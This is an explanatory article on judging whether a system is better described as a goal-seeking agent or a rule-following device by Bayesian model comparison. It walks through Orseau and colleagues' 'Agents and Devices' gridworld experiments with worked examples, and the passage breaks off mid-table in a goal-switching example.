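# Bayesian model comparison between agent and device explanations of behavior

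## Two ways to explain the same behavior

Bayesian model comparison between agent and device explanations is a method for judging, from a system's behavior alone, whether a goal or a rule describes the system better. A goal explanation treats the system as an agent whose actions are steps toward some outcome, while a rule explanation treats it as a device that turns inputs into outputs. An observer calculates how probable the recorded behavior is under each kind of explanation and compares the two probabilities. The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGill and Legg of the AI company DeepMind and the University of Sussex. It combines an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett with a standard tool of Bayesian statistics.

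### Dennett's three stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) starts with a chess-playing computer and describes three strategies, or stances, that an opponent can use to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of the input through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to try it, and people mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a machine doesn't respond because it is unplugged. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the physics, assumes that the machine works as designed, and follows the program's instructions. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the program as well, treats the machine as having goals such as checkmate and information about the position,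 and works out the most rational move.

An observer who ignores more of how a system works has to assume more about it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but the prediction is worthless if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium. Intentional predictions also assume that the machine works, and they further assume that it is well designed, since a badly designed chess program will often not make the best move. Even so, Dennett thought in 1971 that the best chess programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as an opponent's best hope of predicting them. The intentional stance seldom picks out a single move, but in a typical position it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps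 half a dozen sensible ones.

Anyone can take the intentional stance toward anything, but Dennett thinks it is justified only when it helps predict behavior. One could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but Dennett rejects it because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. By contrast, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, an observer can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its training or nervous system. Philosophers dispute whether this kind of usefulness is a fact about the system or about the observer. Dennett holds that observers are free to choose the stance, but that its success or failure is objective.

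### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Orseau and colleagues leave the design stance aside. Their devices are a formal counterpart of the physical stance, and their agents of the intentional stance. Before any mathematics, they discuss three cases from Dennett's later essay *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

A falling stone follows a parabola, and Newtonian mechanics gives the whole path. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground explains only why it comes down. Many paths lead to the ground, so an observer who gives this explanation still has to explain why the stone took this one. The stone is therefore better described as a device.

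The thermostat is a borderline case. As a device, it follows the rule "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating". As an agent, it has the goal of keeping the temperature close to the set point. The two descriptions are about equally simple. The goal is also only loosely tied to temperature. Dennett points out in *True Believers* that the same control mechanism, with other sensors and outputs attached, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. People have long disagreed about whether such systems are agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) cites authors who count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, and others who insist that a thermostat only behaves in some ways as if it were one. If neither description has a clear advantage, this disagreement is perhaps unsurprising.

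The last case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the European champion five games to none. The complete program searches ahead through possible continuations, but its policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and returns a move, can play without the search. Used this way, it is as reactive as a thermostat, yet it plays well. Silver (2016) reports that without any lookahead, AlphaGo's neural networks matched the leading search programs of the time, which simulated thousands of random games. Describing the policy network as a mechanism would take a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. The description "it wants to win at Go" is short, and anyone who knows the game can use it to make predictions.

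Chess has since supplied similar cases. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a network called BT4 that can choose its move in a single pass, with no search. Playing this way, it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Estimates of such networks' strength vary. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" because it goes beyond the evidence, and mentions a searchless program rated 2895 against people in online blitz but 2299 in a tournament of chess engines. Master strength is enough to show that a goal can be the best short description of what a system does, even if the system doesn't plan or contain anything that looks like a goal. "Agent" and "device" are therefore two ways of describing a system, and the agent description can be the better one even for a purely reactive mechanism.

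### Which goal, or any goal at all

Inverse reinforcement learning is a well-established technique for inferring goals from behavior. It takes a record of what a system did, assumes that the system acted more or less rationally, and searches for a goal that would make its actions good choices. Orseau and colleagues cite 2009 work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who modeled people as rational planners and inferred their intentions from their movements. McGregor and colleagues note that the observer usually knows the environment but not the goal.

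The technique assumes that the system has a goal. If "reach the ground" is among the candidate goals for the falling stone, the technique will select it, and for the lectern it will select "stay put". The best goal on a list may still be a poor explanation of the behavior. Orseau and colleagues therefore ask whether the system is better described as an agent or as a device.

MacKay's textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) separates two levels of inference: model fitting, which assumes that a model is true and infers its parameters, and model comparison, which evaluates which of several models the data support. Inverse reinforcement learning fits the agent model, with the goal as the unknown parameter, whereas *Agents and Devices* compares the agent model with the device model.

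McGregor and colleagues stress that mechanistic and goal-based accounts are two kinds of explanation for the same behavior of the same system, not competing hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues also hold that every physical system can be described both ways. But to compute how much sense each description makes to a given observer, they compare the two as if exactly one of them had produced the data.

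### States, actions, policies and goals on a small grid

A toy example can introduce the terms that agent explanations use from the theory of sequential decisions. In a three-by-three grid with walls around the edge, a triangle starts in the bottom left cell, facing up. A red ball is in the top right cell, and a blue ball is in the bottom right cell.

The cell that the triangle occupies is the *state*. At each step the triangle takes one of four *actions*: up, down, left or right. The *environment* is the rule that determines the next state. Here the triangle moves one cell in the chosen direction, or stays where it is if a wall blocks it, but in general the environment may be random. A *utility function* assigns values to states. For example, the goal of reaching the red ball corresponds to a utility of 1 for arriving at the ball's cell and 0 everywhere else.

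A *discount factor* makes an early arrival better than a late one by shrinking the utility with every move after the first. The shortest route from the start to the red ball takes four moves, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the first move along it is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the triangle first bumps into the left wall, it needs five moves and the value drops to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An action is optimal if no other action has a higher value. In the starting cell, up and right are both optimal.

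A *policy* gives the probability of each action in every situation, including situations that never arise. If a perfectly rational agent's goal is the red ball, its policy is to always take an optimal action, choosing at random when several are equally good.

Suppose the triangle moves up, up, right, right. The record of what it saw and did is its *trajectory*. We would expect this trajectory from an agent that wants the red ball, but also from a device with the rule "go straight on until there is a wall ahead, then turn right". If the two balls were swapped, the agent would set off along the bottom row, while the device would still go up. An observer who has only these four moves cannot run that test and has to weigh the two explanations on the evidence available.

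### Weighing explanations with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how to do the weighing. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B).

The ratio P(A) / P(B) is the *prior odds*, the observer's opinion before seeing the data. The ratio P(D | A) / P(D | B) is the *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better A predicted the data than B did. Their product is the *posterior odds*, which determine the posterior probability of each hypothesis.

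For example, hypothesis A might be that a coin is fair, and hypothesis B that it has some unknown bias, with every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Under A, any particular sequence of ten tosses has probability 1/1,024. B is a class of hypotheses, one for each bias, which can give the same sequence different probabilities. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the priors of the biases, is the *marginal likelihood* of the class. For a sequence of ten tosses with h heads, it equals h! (10 − h)! / 11!.

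| Ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 1/1,024 (6.93 nats) | 1/2,310 (7.75 nats) | 2.3 for the fair coin |
| 9 heads, 1 tail | 1/1,024 (6.93 nats) | 1/110 (4.70 nats) | 9.3 for an unknown bias |

The figures in nats are *negative log likelihoods*, or minus the natural logarithm of each probability. Long records have very small probabilities, which are easier to read as logarithms. A lower figure means a better prediction, and the difference between two figures is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. A difference of one nat is a Bayes factor of about 2.7, and a difference of seven nats is a factor of about 1,100.

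With equal prior odds, nine heads in ten tosses raise the probability that the coin has an unknown bias from 50% to about 90%. Someone who took the coin from a bank roll and began at 99 to 1 for a fair coin would apply the same Bayes factor and still favor a fair coin, at about 11 to 1.

With six heads, a coin with a bias of exactly 0.6 gives the observed sequence a probability of about 0.0012, compared with 0.0010 for the fair coin. The best member of class B therefore fits better than A, but B still loses because it also spreads its prior probability over coins that predict the data badly, such as those that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails. MacKay makes the general point that a flexible model can accommodate many possible data sets, so it has to spread its probability thinly over them and assigns little to whichever one occurs. The comparison therefore penalizes flexibility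 without a separately added preference for simple theories.

MacKay considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4 to the previous number" fits it, and so does the cubic formula −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, where x is the previous number. The cubic gives −19.9 as the next number. MacKay lets the starting number and the added number range over the integers from −50 to 50, and lets the cubic's coefficients be fractions with numerators in that range and denominators up to 50. The arithmetic family gives the data a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the cubic family about 2.5 in a trillion. Both families contain a rule that fits perfectly, but the Bayes factor favors the arithmetic family by forty million to one.

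MacKay approximates a model's marginal likelihood as the likelihood of its best-fitting member times an "Occam factor", the fraction of its prior possibilities that remain plausible given the data. On the small grid, this approximation is exact. Suppose the observer considers two goals, the red ball and the blue ball, each with a prior of 1/2, and only agents that never make mistakes. An agent heading for the red ball has two equally good actions at each of the first two steps and one best action at each of the last two, so it produces up, up, right, right with probability 1/4. An agent heading for the blue ball would never start by going up. The marginal likelihood of the agent model is therefore the best-fit likelihood of 1/4 times an Occam factor of 1/2, which is 1/8, with a negative log of 2.08 nats.

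Each device chooses its next action based on its last action (counted as "up" at the start) and whether there is a wall directly ahead. With eight possible situations and four possible actions in each, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 rules, all with the same prior. The trajectory passes through three of the eight situations, and one rule in 64 gives the observed action in all three. Those rules give the trajectory probability 1 and the rest give it probability 0, so the marginal likelihood of the devices is 1/64, which is 4.16 nats as a negative log.

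The Bayes factor is 8 in favor of the agents, so with equal prior odds the probability that the triangle is an agent is 8/9. The best device fits the four moves four times as well as the best agent, but the devices do worse as a group because so many of them would have moved differently. A different choice of devices can reverse the result. If the observer considers only rules that go straight until there is a wall ahead, 256 rules remain, a quarter of them fit, and the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of a device.

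## The agents-and-devices definition

The agents on the small grid never made mistakes and the devices followed fixed rules, so one stray move could reduce the probability of every agent hypothesis to zero. Orseau and colleagues therefore let both agents and devices err, and average over the unknown amount of error. They measure agency as the posterior probability that an observer assigns to "agent", given a trajectory, a set of possible devices and a set of possible goals.

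### Two mixtures and a posterior

At each time step t, the system receives an input x_t and returns an output y_t, each from a finite set. The sequence of these pairs is the interaction history, or trajectory. Without subscripts, x and y stand for the whole sequences of inputs and outputs. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows what the system is and which signals go in and out of it.

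A device d is a function that takes the history so far and returns a probability for every possible next output. A fixed rule is the special case in which one output always has probability 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the outputs that actually occurred gives d(y | x), the probability that the device produces y when it receives x. The observer gives each device a prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1. The device mixture is the weighted average

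M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x),

where the sum runs over all devices. This is the marginal likelihood of the device class, just as the average over biases was the marginal likelihood of the unknown coin. The inputs stand to the right of the bar because no hypothesis has to predict them, so an erratic environment doesn't count against either kind of explanation.

An observer can also calculate M_d one step at a time. After each output, the observer uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the devices that gave that output a high probability and lower the weights of the others. The mixture's next prediction is the average of the devices' predictions under the new weights. The product of these one-step predictions is M_d(y | x).

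A mixture never predicts much worse than its best member. Since M_d(y | x) is at least w_d × d(y | x) for every device d, the mixture's negative log likelihood exceeds that of any device by at most ln(1/w_d). With four equally weighted hypotheses, the excess is at most 1.39 nats, however long the trajectory. Orseau and colleagues use this bound to recommend a mixture of all computable devices under the Solomonoff prior as an ideal, but their experiments use a far smaller class.

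The agent mixture M_g has the same form, with a goal in place of each device. If U is the set of utility functions that the observer considers, w_u the prior weight of u, and π_u(y | x) the probability that a system with goal u produces the outputs y, then

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x).

A device is already a list of probabilities for outputs, but π_u has to be derived from the utility function u, and most of the definition describes that derivation.

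The overall mixture M_s gives each class a prior of one half:

M_s(y | x) = ½ M_d(y | x) + ½ M_g(y | x).

Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

The equal priors cancel, so the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor M_g / M_d. Bayes' rule also gives the posterior probability of a single goal, ½ w_u π_u(y | x) / M_s(y | x), and similarly that of a single device. The observer can therefore use one calculation to decide both whether to describe the system as an agent and which goal to attribute to it.

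Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, had sketched a similar two-level scheme as work in progress. On the upper level, an observer chooses between intentional, animate and inanimate models of a motion. On the lower level, the observer chooses a specific explanation within that model, such as a particular goal. Their published experiments left out the choice between intentional and inanimate models, because the instructions told participants that the moving dots were intelligent aliens with goals. They did compare kinds of goals at the upper level. In their third experiment, in which some dots kept making a detour through the same place, a model with subgoals fit better than one in which the goal could change at any time, with a negative log likelihood of 236.5 against 294.3. In each of the three experiments, the model with the best marginal likelihood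 also best matched the participants' judgments. M_s extends this kind of comparison to systems that may have no goal.

The result can only be as good as the classes of agents and devices being compared. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) studies how a given behavior can be interpreted as an agent's. It contrasts this approach with attempts to separate agents from non-agents empirically, which assume that well-defined classes of both are given. Orseau and colleagues define both classes for a grid like the one with the triangle, but larger and with balloons in four colors.

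### From a goal to a probability for each action

The observer needs a model of the environment to work out what a system with a given goal would do. This model gives the probability of each next input after a given history and action. It may be a known map or a mixture of possible environments that the agent updates as it learns, so the general definition covers agents that start out ignorant of their surroundings.

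The utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history at each step. With a discount factor γ below 1, the value of taking action a after history h is

V(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′, a′)].

Here h′ is the history after the action and the environment's response, a′ is the next action, and E is the average over whatever is random. The definition is recursive because the value of an action depends on the value of the next one. For an agent that plans to act optimally from then on, a′ is always an action with the highest value.

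On a grid with a known map, the observer can replace histories with positions and solve the equation for each goal. When the triangle on the small grid is in the top left cell and its goal is the red ball in the top right, going right is worth 0.9 because it allows the triangle to reach the ball in two moves total. Going up or left hits a wall and wastes one step, so either is worth 0.81. Going down leads away from the ball and wastes two steps, so it is worth 0.73. The set of optimal actions therefore contains only "right".

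Orseau and colleagues want agents that are only approximately rational, so they use an epsilon-greedy policy. With probability 1 − ε the agent picks one of the optimal actions, and with probability ε it picks one of the others, choosing evenly within each group. If n of the A available actions are optimal, the probability of a particular action is

(1 − ε) / n if it is optimal, and ε / (A − n) if it is not.

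With ε = 0.1, the triangle in the top left cell goes right with probability 0.9 and makes each of the other three moves with probability 0.033. (If all actions are equally good, there are no others to pick, and the formula leaves the probability ε unassigned.)

This differs slightly from the usual epsilon-greedy policy, in which the random choice covers all actions, including the best ones. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) uses the same variant and explains that at ε = 1 it always chooses a suboptimal action, while the usual policy is uniformly random. This makes the variant suitable for studying systems that avoid a goal. With four actions, one of them optimal, the variant is uniformly random at ε = 0.75, and at any higher ε the agent chooses the best action less often than chance. Orseau and colleagues chose the variant because it makes the next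 step of the derivation easy.

Neither version distinguishes small mistakes from large ones, so moving away from the ball is as probable as bumping into a wall. A common alternative makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βV), where V is the action's value and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. With β = 20, the triangle in the top left cell would go right 73% of the time, bump into each wall 12% of the time and go down only 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues use this rule. Ramachandran and Amir also use it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they explicitly assume that the observed system is not epsilon-greedy. Orseau and colleagues adapt their method. The exponential rule is arguably the more natural account of error, but it depends on the numerical scale of the utilities, and averaging over β gives no comparably simple formula.

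### Averaging over the error rate

The observer doesn't know ε. Suppose that in T steps the system took m actions that were optimal for goal u and T − m that were not, and that n_k actions were optimal at step k. For a fixed ε, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of three parts:

- 1/n_k for every step with an optimal action,
- 1/(A − n_k) for every step with a non-optimal action,
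- (1 − ε)^m × ε^(T − m).

Only the last part contains ε. If every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, its average is

∫ (1 − ε)^m ε^(T − m) dε = m! (T − m)! / (T + 1)!.

This is the integral behind the coin with an unknown bias, with optimal actions in place of heads. It also equals 1/(T + 1) times 1/C(T, m), where C(T, m) = T! / (m! (T − m)!) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose m steps out of T. The agent likelihood is therefore

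π_u(y | x) = [∏ 1/n_k] × [∏ 1/(A − n_k)] × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, m),

with the first product over the optimal steps and the second over the others.

The factor 1/(T + 1) arises because a uniform prior on ε makes every number of optimal steps from 0 to T equally probable. The inverse binomial coefficient arises because, given the number of optimal steps, every arrangement of the optimal and non-optimal steps is equally probable. The two products are the probabilities of the particular actions within the optimal and non-optimal groups.

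For example, if there are ten steps, each with four available actions and one optimal action, a run with no mistakes has probability 1/11. A run with one mistake has probability 1/11 × 1/10 × 1/3 = 1/330, and a run with two has probability 1/11 × 1/45 × 1/9 = 1/4,455. The probability does not depend on when the mistakes happen.

The probability of a flawless run also follows from multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The first action is optimal with probability 1/2. The probability that the next action is optimal rises to 2/3 after one optimal action, to 3/4 after two, and to (k + 1)/(k + 2) after k in a row, which is Laplace's rule of succession. The product of the first T of these fractions is 1/(T + 1).

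The usual epsilon-greedy policy would give a long flawless run about 4/3 of this probability, because it puts no prior weight on agents that avoid the goal. The difference is small, but with the usual policy the integral doesn't reduce to a few factorials if the trajectory contains mistakes.

On the small grid, all four of the triangle's moves were optimal for the red ball, and the first two had an equally good alternative, so the likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/20. For the blue ball, the two moves up were mistakes and the two moves right were optimal. The likelihood is 1/720, compared with zero in the earlier calculation, which assumed infallible agents. With a weight of 1/2 on each goal, M_g is 37/1,440, or about 1/39.

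### Devices that react to what is in front of them

The devices in Orseau and colleagues' experiments, like those on the small grid, respond to the cell directly ahead and to their own last action. The cell ahead can be empty or contain a wall or a balloon in one of four colors, and there are four possible last actions. This gives 24 combinations, which Orseau and colleagues call contexts, and allows 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 281 trillion.

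"Agents and Devices" describes devices as fixed rules with an occasional error, but its formula allows a wider range of behavior. Each context has its own set of four action probabilities, and every set that adds up to 1 is equally likely before any behavior is observed. A device can therefore always turn right at a wall, turn right at a wall 60% of the time, or move at random.

If the system has visited a context N times and taken the four actions n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, averaging over all possible sets of probabilities gives

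3! × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (N + 3)!.

M_d is the product of this expression over all contexts. For A actions instead of four, replace the 3 with A − 1 in both places. A context that the system never visited contributes a factor of 1, so the observer can ignore it.

In the simpler one-step version, if the system has taken an action n times in N visits to a context, the mixture gives that action probability (n + 1)/(N + 4) on the next visit, as if the observer had already seen each of the four actions once. The first action in a new context therefore always has probability 1/4. If the system repeats it on every visit, its probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Each context has its own probabilities, so observations in one don't affect predictions in another. Even if a system has turned right at a hundred walls while heading up, the mixture still gives each action probability 1/4 at the first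 wall it meets while heading left.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) restate both mixtures and, as a rough approximation, replace the devices with policies drawn uniformly at random. The definition allows this because any model that assigns probabilities to outputs can serve as M_d.

On the small grid, the triangle made its first two moves in the same context (last action up, no wall ahead), and it went up both times. That context contributes 3! × 2! / 5! = 1/10. The triangle visited two other contexts once each, and each contributes 1/4, so M_d is 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/160.

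Substituting these figures into M_s gives contributions, in units of 1/1,440, of 36 from the red-ball goal, 1 from the blue-ball goal and 9 from the devices. The posterior probability of "agent" is therefore 37/46, or 80%, with the red ball accounting for 78 percentage points and the blue ball for 2. The earlier calculation, which used infallible agents and fixed rules, gave 89%. Allowing for error reduced the marginal likelihood of both classes, but the agents' fell more because four good moves in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

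### A straight line toward a balloon

A simpler trajectory shows how the two formulas behave as evidence accumulates. The triangle is in a long corridor, facing right, with one balloon ahead of it and the other three directly behind. It takes T steps to the right, and the record ends before the triangle reaches the balloon. Every step therefore has the same context, in which the last action was "right" and the cell ahead is empty.

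For the balloon ahead, "right" is the only optimal action at every step, so π_u is 1/(T + 1). With a weight of 1/4 for each goal, this contributes 1/(4(T + 1)) to the agent mixture. For the devices, the context formula with T visits and the same action every time gives 3! × T! / (T + 3)!, which simplifies to

M_d = 6 / ((T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)).

Dividing the agent figure by this gives the approximate odds for "agent":

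M_g / M_d ≈ (T + 2)(T + 3) / 24.

| Steps | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Odds for "agent" | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/16 (2.77 nats) | 1/20 (3.00 nats) | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1/44 (3.78 nats) | 1/286 (5.66 nats) | 6.5 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 1/124 (4.82 nats) | 1/5,456 (8.60 nats) | 44 | 0.98 |

These figures leave out the three balloons behind the triangle. A system that wanted one of them would have made a mistake at every step, so each of these goals has a likelihood of 3^(−T)/(T + 1). Including them multiplies the odds by 1 + 3^(1 − T). This raises the odds from 1.25 to 1.39 at three steps and makes a negligible difference at ten. With a single step the factor is 2 and the odds are exactly 1, as they should be, because one move to the right is equally compatible with a goal on the right and a rule for going right.

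From then on, each step raises the odds in favor of the agents. After k steps to the right, an agent that wants the balloon ahead takes another with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2), while the device mixture gives that step probability (k + 1)/(k + 4). After ten steps these probabilities are 92% and 79%. Both approach 1, but the device mixture's does so more slowly, so the odds grow roughly as the square of the number of steps.

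### A rolling ball gets the same verdict

A ball rolled down the corridor produces the same inputs and outputs as a triangle heading for a goal, so the calculation gives it the same posterior probability of being an agent, 0.87 after ten steps and 0.98 after thirty. An observer who knows that things in this corridor are usually balls can start with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a device, but "agent" still becomes the more probable explanation after 47 steps.

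Most people would judge the ball differently. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews experiments with simple moving shapes and reports that steady motion in one direction typically doesn't make an object look animate. A shape looks animate when it starts moving, changes speed or turns without anything touching it. The grid can't record most of this, because every move covers one cell per step and no input shows whether something pushed the ball. Straight motion toward an object can still suggest a goal if the mover propels itself. In one experiment the paper describes, three-month-old infants watched a self-propelled box move persistently toward a cone and treated the cone as its goal.

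Orseau and colleagues set out to model an artificial reasoner, not people, so a mismatch with human judgment does not refute the definition. The result still fits awkwardly with their own example of the falling stone. Mechanics predicts both the ball's path and the stone's, but the device class on the grid contains only reactions to contexts, and the observer has to learn each one from scratch.

The result also depends on the list of candidate goals. With four candidates, the right one starts with a weight of 1/4. If there were 100 candidates and only one of them lay ahead, the odds in favor of an agent would be (T + 2)(T + 3)/600, and they would take 22 steps to become even. If all four balloons were behind the ball, every step would be a mistake for every goal, and ten steps would favor a device by about 2,300 to 1. The result would differ from the case with a balloon ahead even though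 the ball moved in the same way, because no balloon would be in its path.

Even with a balloon ahead, the agents lead because the two classes model error differently. An agent has a single error rate, while a device has four probabilities in each context, three of which can vary freely. The devices therefore give a perfectly regular record a lower probability than the agents do, and the gap widens with every step. Suppose instead that each device followed a fixed rule and, like an agent, had one unknown error rate. In the corridor, the four possible rules for the single context would then correspond exactly to the four goals, with the same weights and likelihoods. M_d would equal M_g at every step, and the posterior probability of "agent" would stay at one half however far the ball rolled.

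## The gridworld experiments

The rolling ball is an awkward case for the definition, but the same formulas mostly give the expected answers on a larger map. Orseau and colleagues built a simulator in which a yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They chose the triangle's moves themselves, so there is no real agent or device in the simulator to check the calculation against. They report the scores of both mixtures for six paths.

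### What each class can use

The balloons stay in place, and walls block the triangle. A device's move depends only on the cell ahead and its own last move. Orseau and colleagues print one of the possible rules in full. Under that rule, the device keeps going in the same direction in 20 of the 24 contexts. In the other four, where there is a wall ahead, it makes a quarter turn, always to the same side.

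An agent hypothesis uses the whole map, which the observer needs to work out the optimal actions for each balloon, while a device hypothesis uses only a single cell. A device can't follow a rule like "turn left at the second corner", because the second corner may look exactly like the first.

Every move on the grid that doesn't hit a wall takes the triangle one step closer to a given balloon or one step farther away, measured along the shortest route. Moves that bring it closer are optimal for that balloon, and all others are mistakes. The number of mistakes in a path therefore depends largely on its length and endpoints, which helps explain some of the scores.

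### Six paths and their scores

The scores are negative log likelihoods in nats, so lower is better. The odds follow from the difference between the two scores, assuming equal priors for agents and devices.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
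| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 moves where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | about 31 million to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The agent score for the path with a change of goal comes from an agent mixture modified to allow such changes. The other five agent scores come from the ordinary mixture.

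The odds compare the two mixtures only with each other. A uniform predictor, which gives every move a probability of 1/4, provides an outside baseline. Its log loss is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per move, which totals 34.66 nats for the circles and 91.50 for the detour. The device mixture has a lower loss than this baseline on both paths, but the agent mixture has a lower loss only on the detour.

### Circles and walls

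When the triangle runs in circles, it meets the same four contexts repeatedly and always takes the same action in each. The first lap adds 5.55 nats to the device mixture's score, because all four contexts are new and each first action has probability 1/4. By the sixth lap, the mixture has adjusted enough that a lap adds only 1.62 nats. The formula gives a total of 18.08 nats for 25 moves around a loop of four cells. The paper prints 18.01, which is probably a mistake, since it also gives the gap between the two scores as 19.40, which is 37.48 minus 18.08.

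The agents do badly because the triangle moves in a closed loop. For any balloon, half of the moves in each lap bring the triangle closer and half take it farther away, so 12 or 13 of the 25 moves are mistakes. There are 5,200,300 ways to place 12 mistakes among 25 moves, and the agent likelihood assigns equal probability to all of them. The number and timing of the mistakes alone add 18.72 nats to the agents' score, which is more than the devices' entire score, even before counting which wrong moves the triangle made.

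The path that turns at walls suggests a goal. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say the system "wants to avoid walls", but that this impression of agency fades once one has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The scores also favor the device explanation, at 26.09 nats for the devices and 43.33 for the agents.

However, Orseau and colleagues gave the agents only the four balloons as goals, so the scores show only that the path is a poor way of reaching a balloon. Adding a goal of avoiding walls probably would not have changed the result, if avoiding walls means never bumping into one. Next to a wall, three of the four actions avoid a bump, and an agent with this goal has no reason to prefer any of them. Even if it never erred, it would give each move along the wall a probability of only 1/3. The device mixture does better from the second visit to a context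 onward, when it gives a repeated action a probability of 2/5, and its lead grows from there. The triangle may well want to avoid walls, but that goal is not specific enough to predict which way it will go.

### A direct route and a detour

The triangle takes the shortest route to the magenta balloon, and the agent explanation scores 6.85 nats higher than the device explanation. To illustrate how the agent explanation's score could arise, suppose the route had 19 moves, all optimal, and ten of them had an equally good alternative. The agent mixture would then lose 1.4 nats to uncertainty about which of the four balloons was the goal, 3.0 to uncertainty about the error rate, and 6.9 to the ten ties, for a total of 11.3.

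The device explanation scores not far below the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues note that a device description of this path is still relatively simple, presumably because a short route consists largely of straight stretches. An observer who started with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a device would finish with odds of only about 10 to 1 in favor of an agent.

The route to the blue balloon is much less efficient, with 66 moves where 36 would do. If the triangle never hit a wall, 51 of its moves brought it closer and 15 took it away, since the two numbers must add up to 66 and differ by 36, so 23% of its moves were mistakes. These mistakes lower the agent hypothesis's score, because it takes 33.2 nats to specify which 15 of the 66 moves they were and up to 16.5 more to specify which wrong action the triangle took each time. Even so, the agents score 19 nats better than the die, while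 the devices score only 8 nats better.

Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the inefficiency. Their formula has no term for difficulty, so the effect has to come from the number of optimal actions at each step. In a corridor, only one action in four leads onward, and a system not seeking the balloon would take it about a quarter of the time. A triangle that chooses correctly at most steps of a long, narrow route is unlikely to have done so by luck. A device hypothesis can capture that the triangle tends to keep going straight, but it cannot predict where the triangle will turn.

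### A change of goal

On the fifth path, the triangle heads toward one balloon but turns before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The paper calls the first balloon magenta in one sentence and blue in later ones, and blue fits its account of the goal probabilities.) Under the ordinary agent mixture, this path scores 92.14 nats. No matter which single balloon is taken as the goal, a large part of the path leads the wrong way, so the device explanation is favored by about a trillion to one.

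That seems wrong for a path made of two purposeful stretches. Orseau and colleagues credit Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum with the point that people often switch goals midway, and they want a system that does so to count as an agent. Their solution comes from data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) used it to improve an algorithm that predicts a file bit by bit. An ordinary mixture predicts nearly as well as its best single member, which helps little if every member fails on part of the data. Veness and colleagues therefore average over sequences of models, one model for each time step. They trace variants of the idea to several fields and cite, among others, work from 1998 on following the best of several experts as the best one changes.

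The number of sequences is enormous. Four goals and 50 moves allow 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. Fortunately, the observer doesn't have to list them. It is enough to keep one weight per goal and adjust the weights after every move. In the version that Orseau and colleagues use, the system keeps its goal after move t with probability t/(t + 1), and with probability 1/(t + 1) it draws a new goal from the original list. The weight of goal u for the next move is therefore

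w_{t+1}(u) = t/(t + 1) × P_t(u) + 1/(t + 1) × w_1(u),

where P_t(u) is the probability of the goal after move t according to Bayes' rule, and w_1(u) is its original weight. This is the *switching prior*. The new draw can pick the old goal again, so with four goals the probability of a real change is three quarters of 1/(t + 1). Veness and colleagues exclude that possibility, which makes each change slightly cheaper.

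The three-by-three grid, with the red ball at the top right and the blue ball at the bottom right, illustrates the rule. In this example, the triangle starts at the bottom left and moves up twice, down twice, and then right twice to the blue ball. Each ball has a weight of 1/2, and the error rate is 0.1. The table gives the probability that the goal is the blue ball after each move.

| Move | Goal never changes | Goal can change |
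|---|---|---|
| Up | 7% | 7% |
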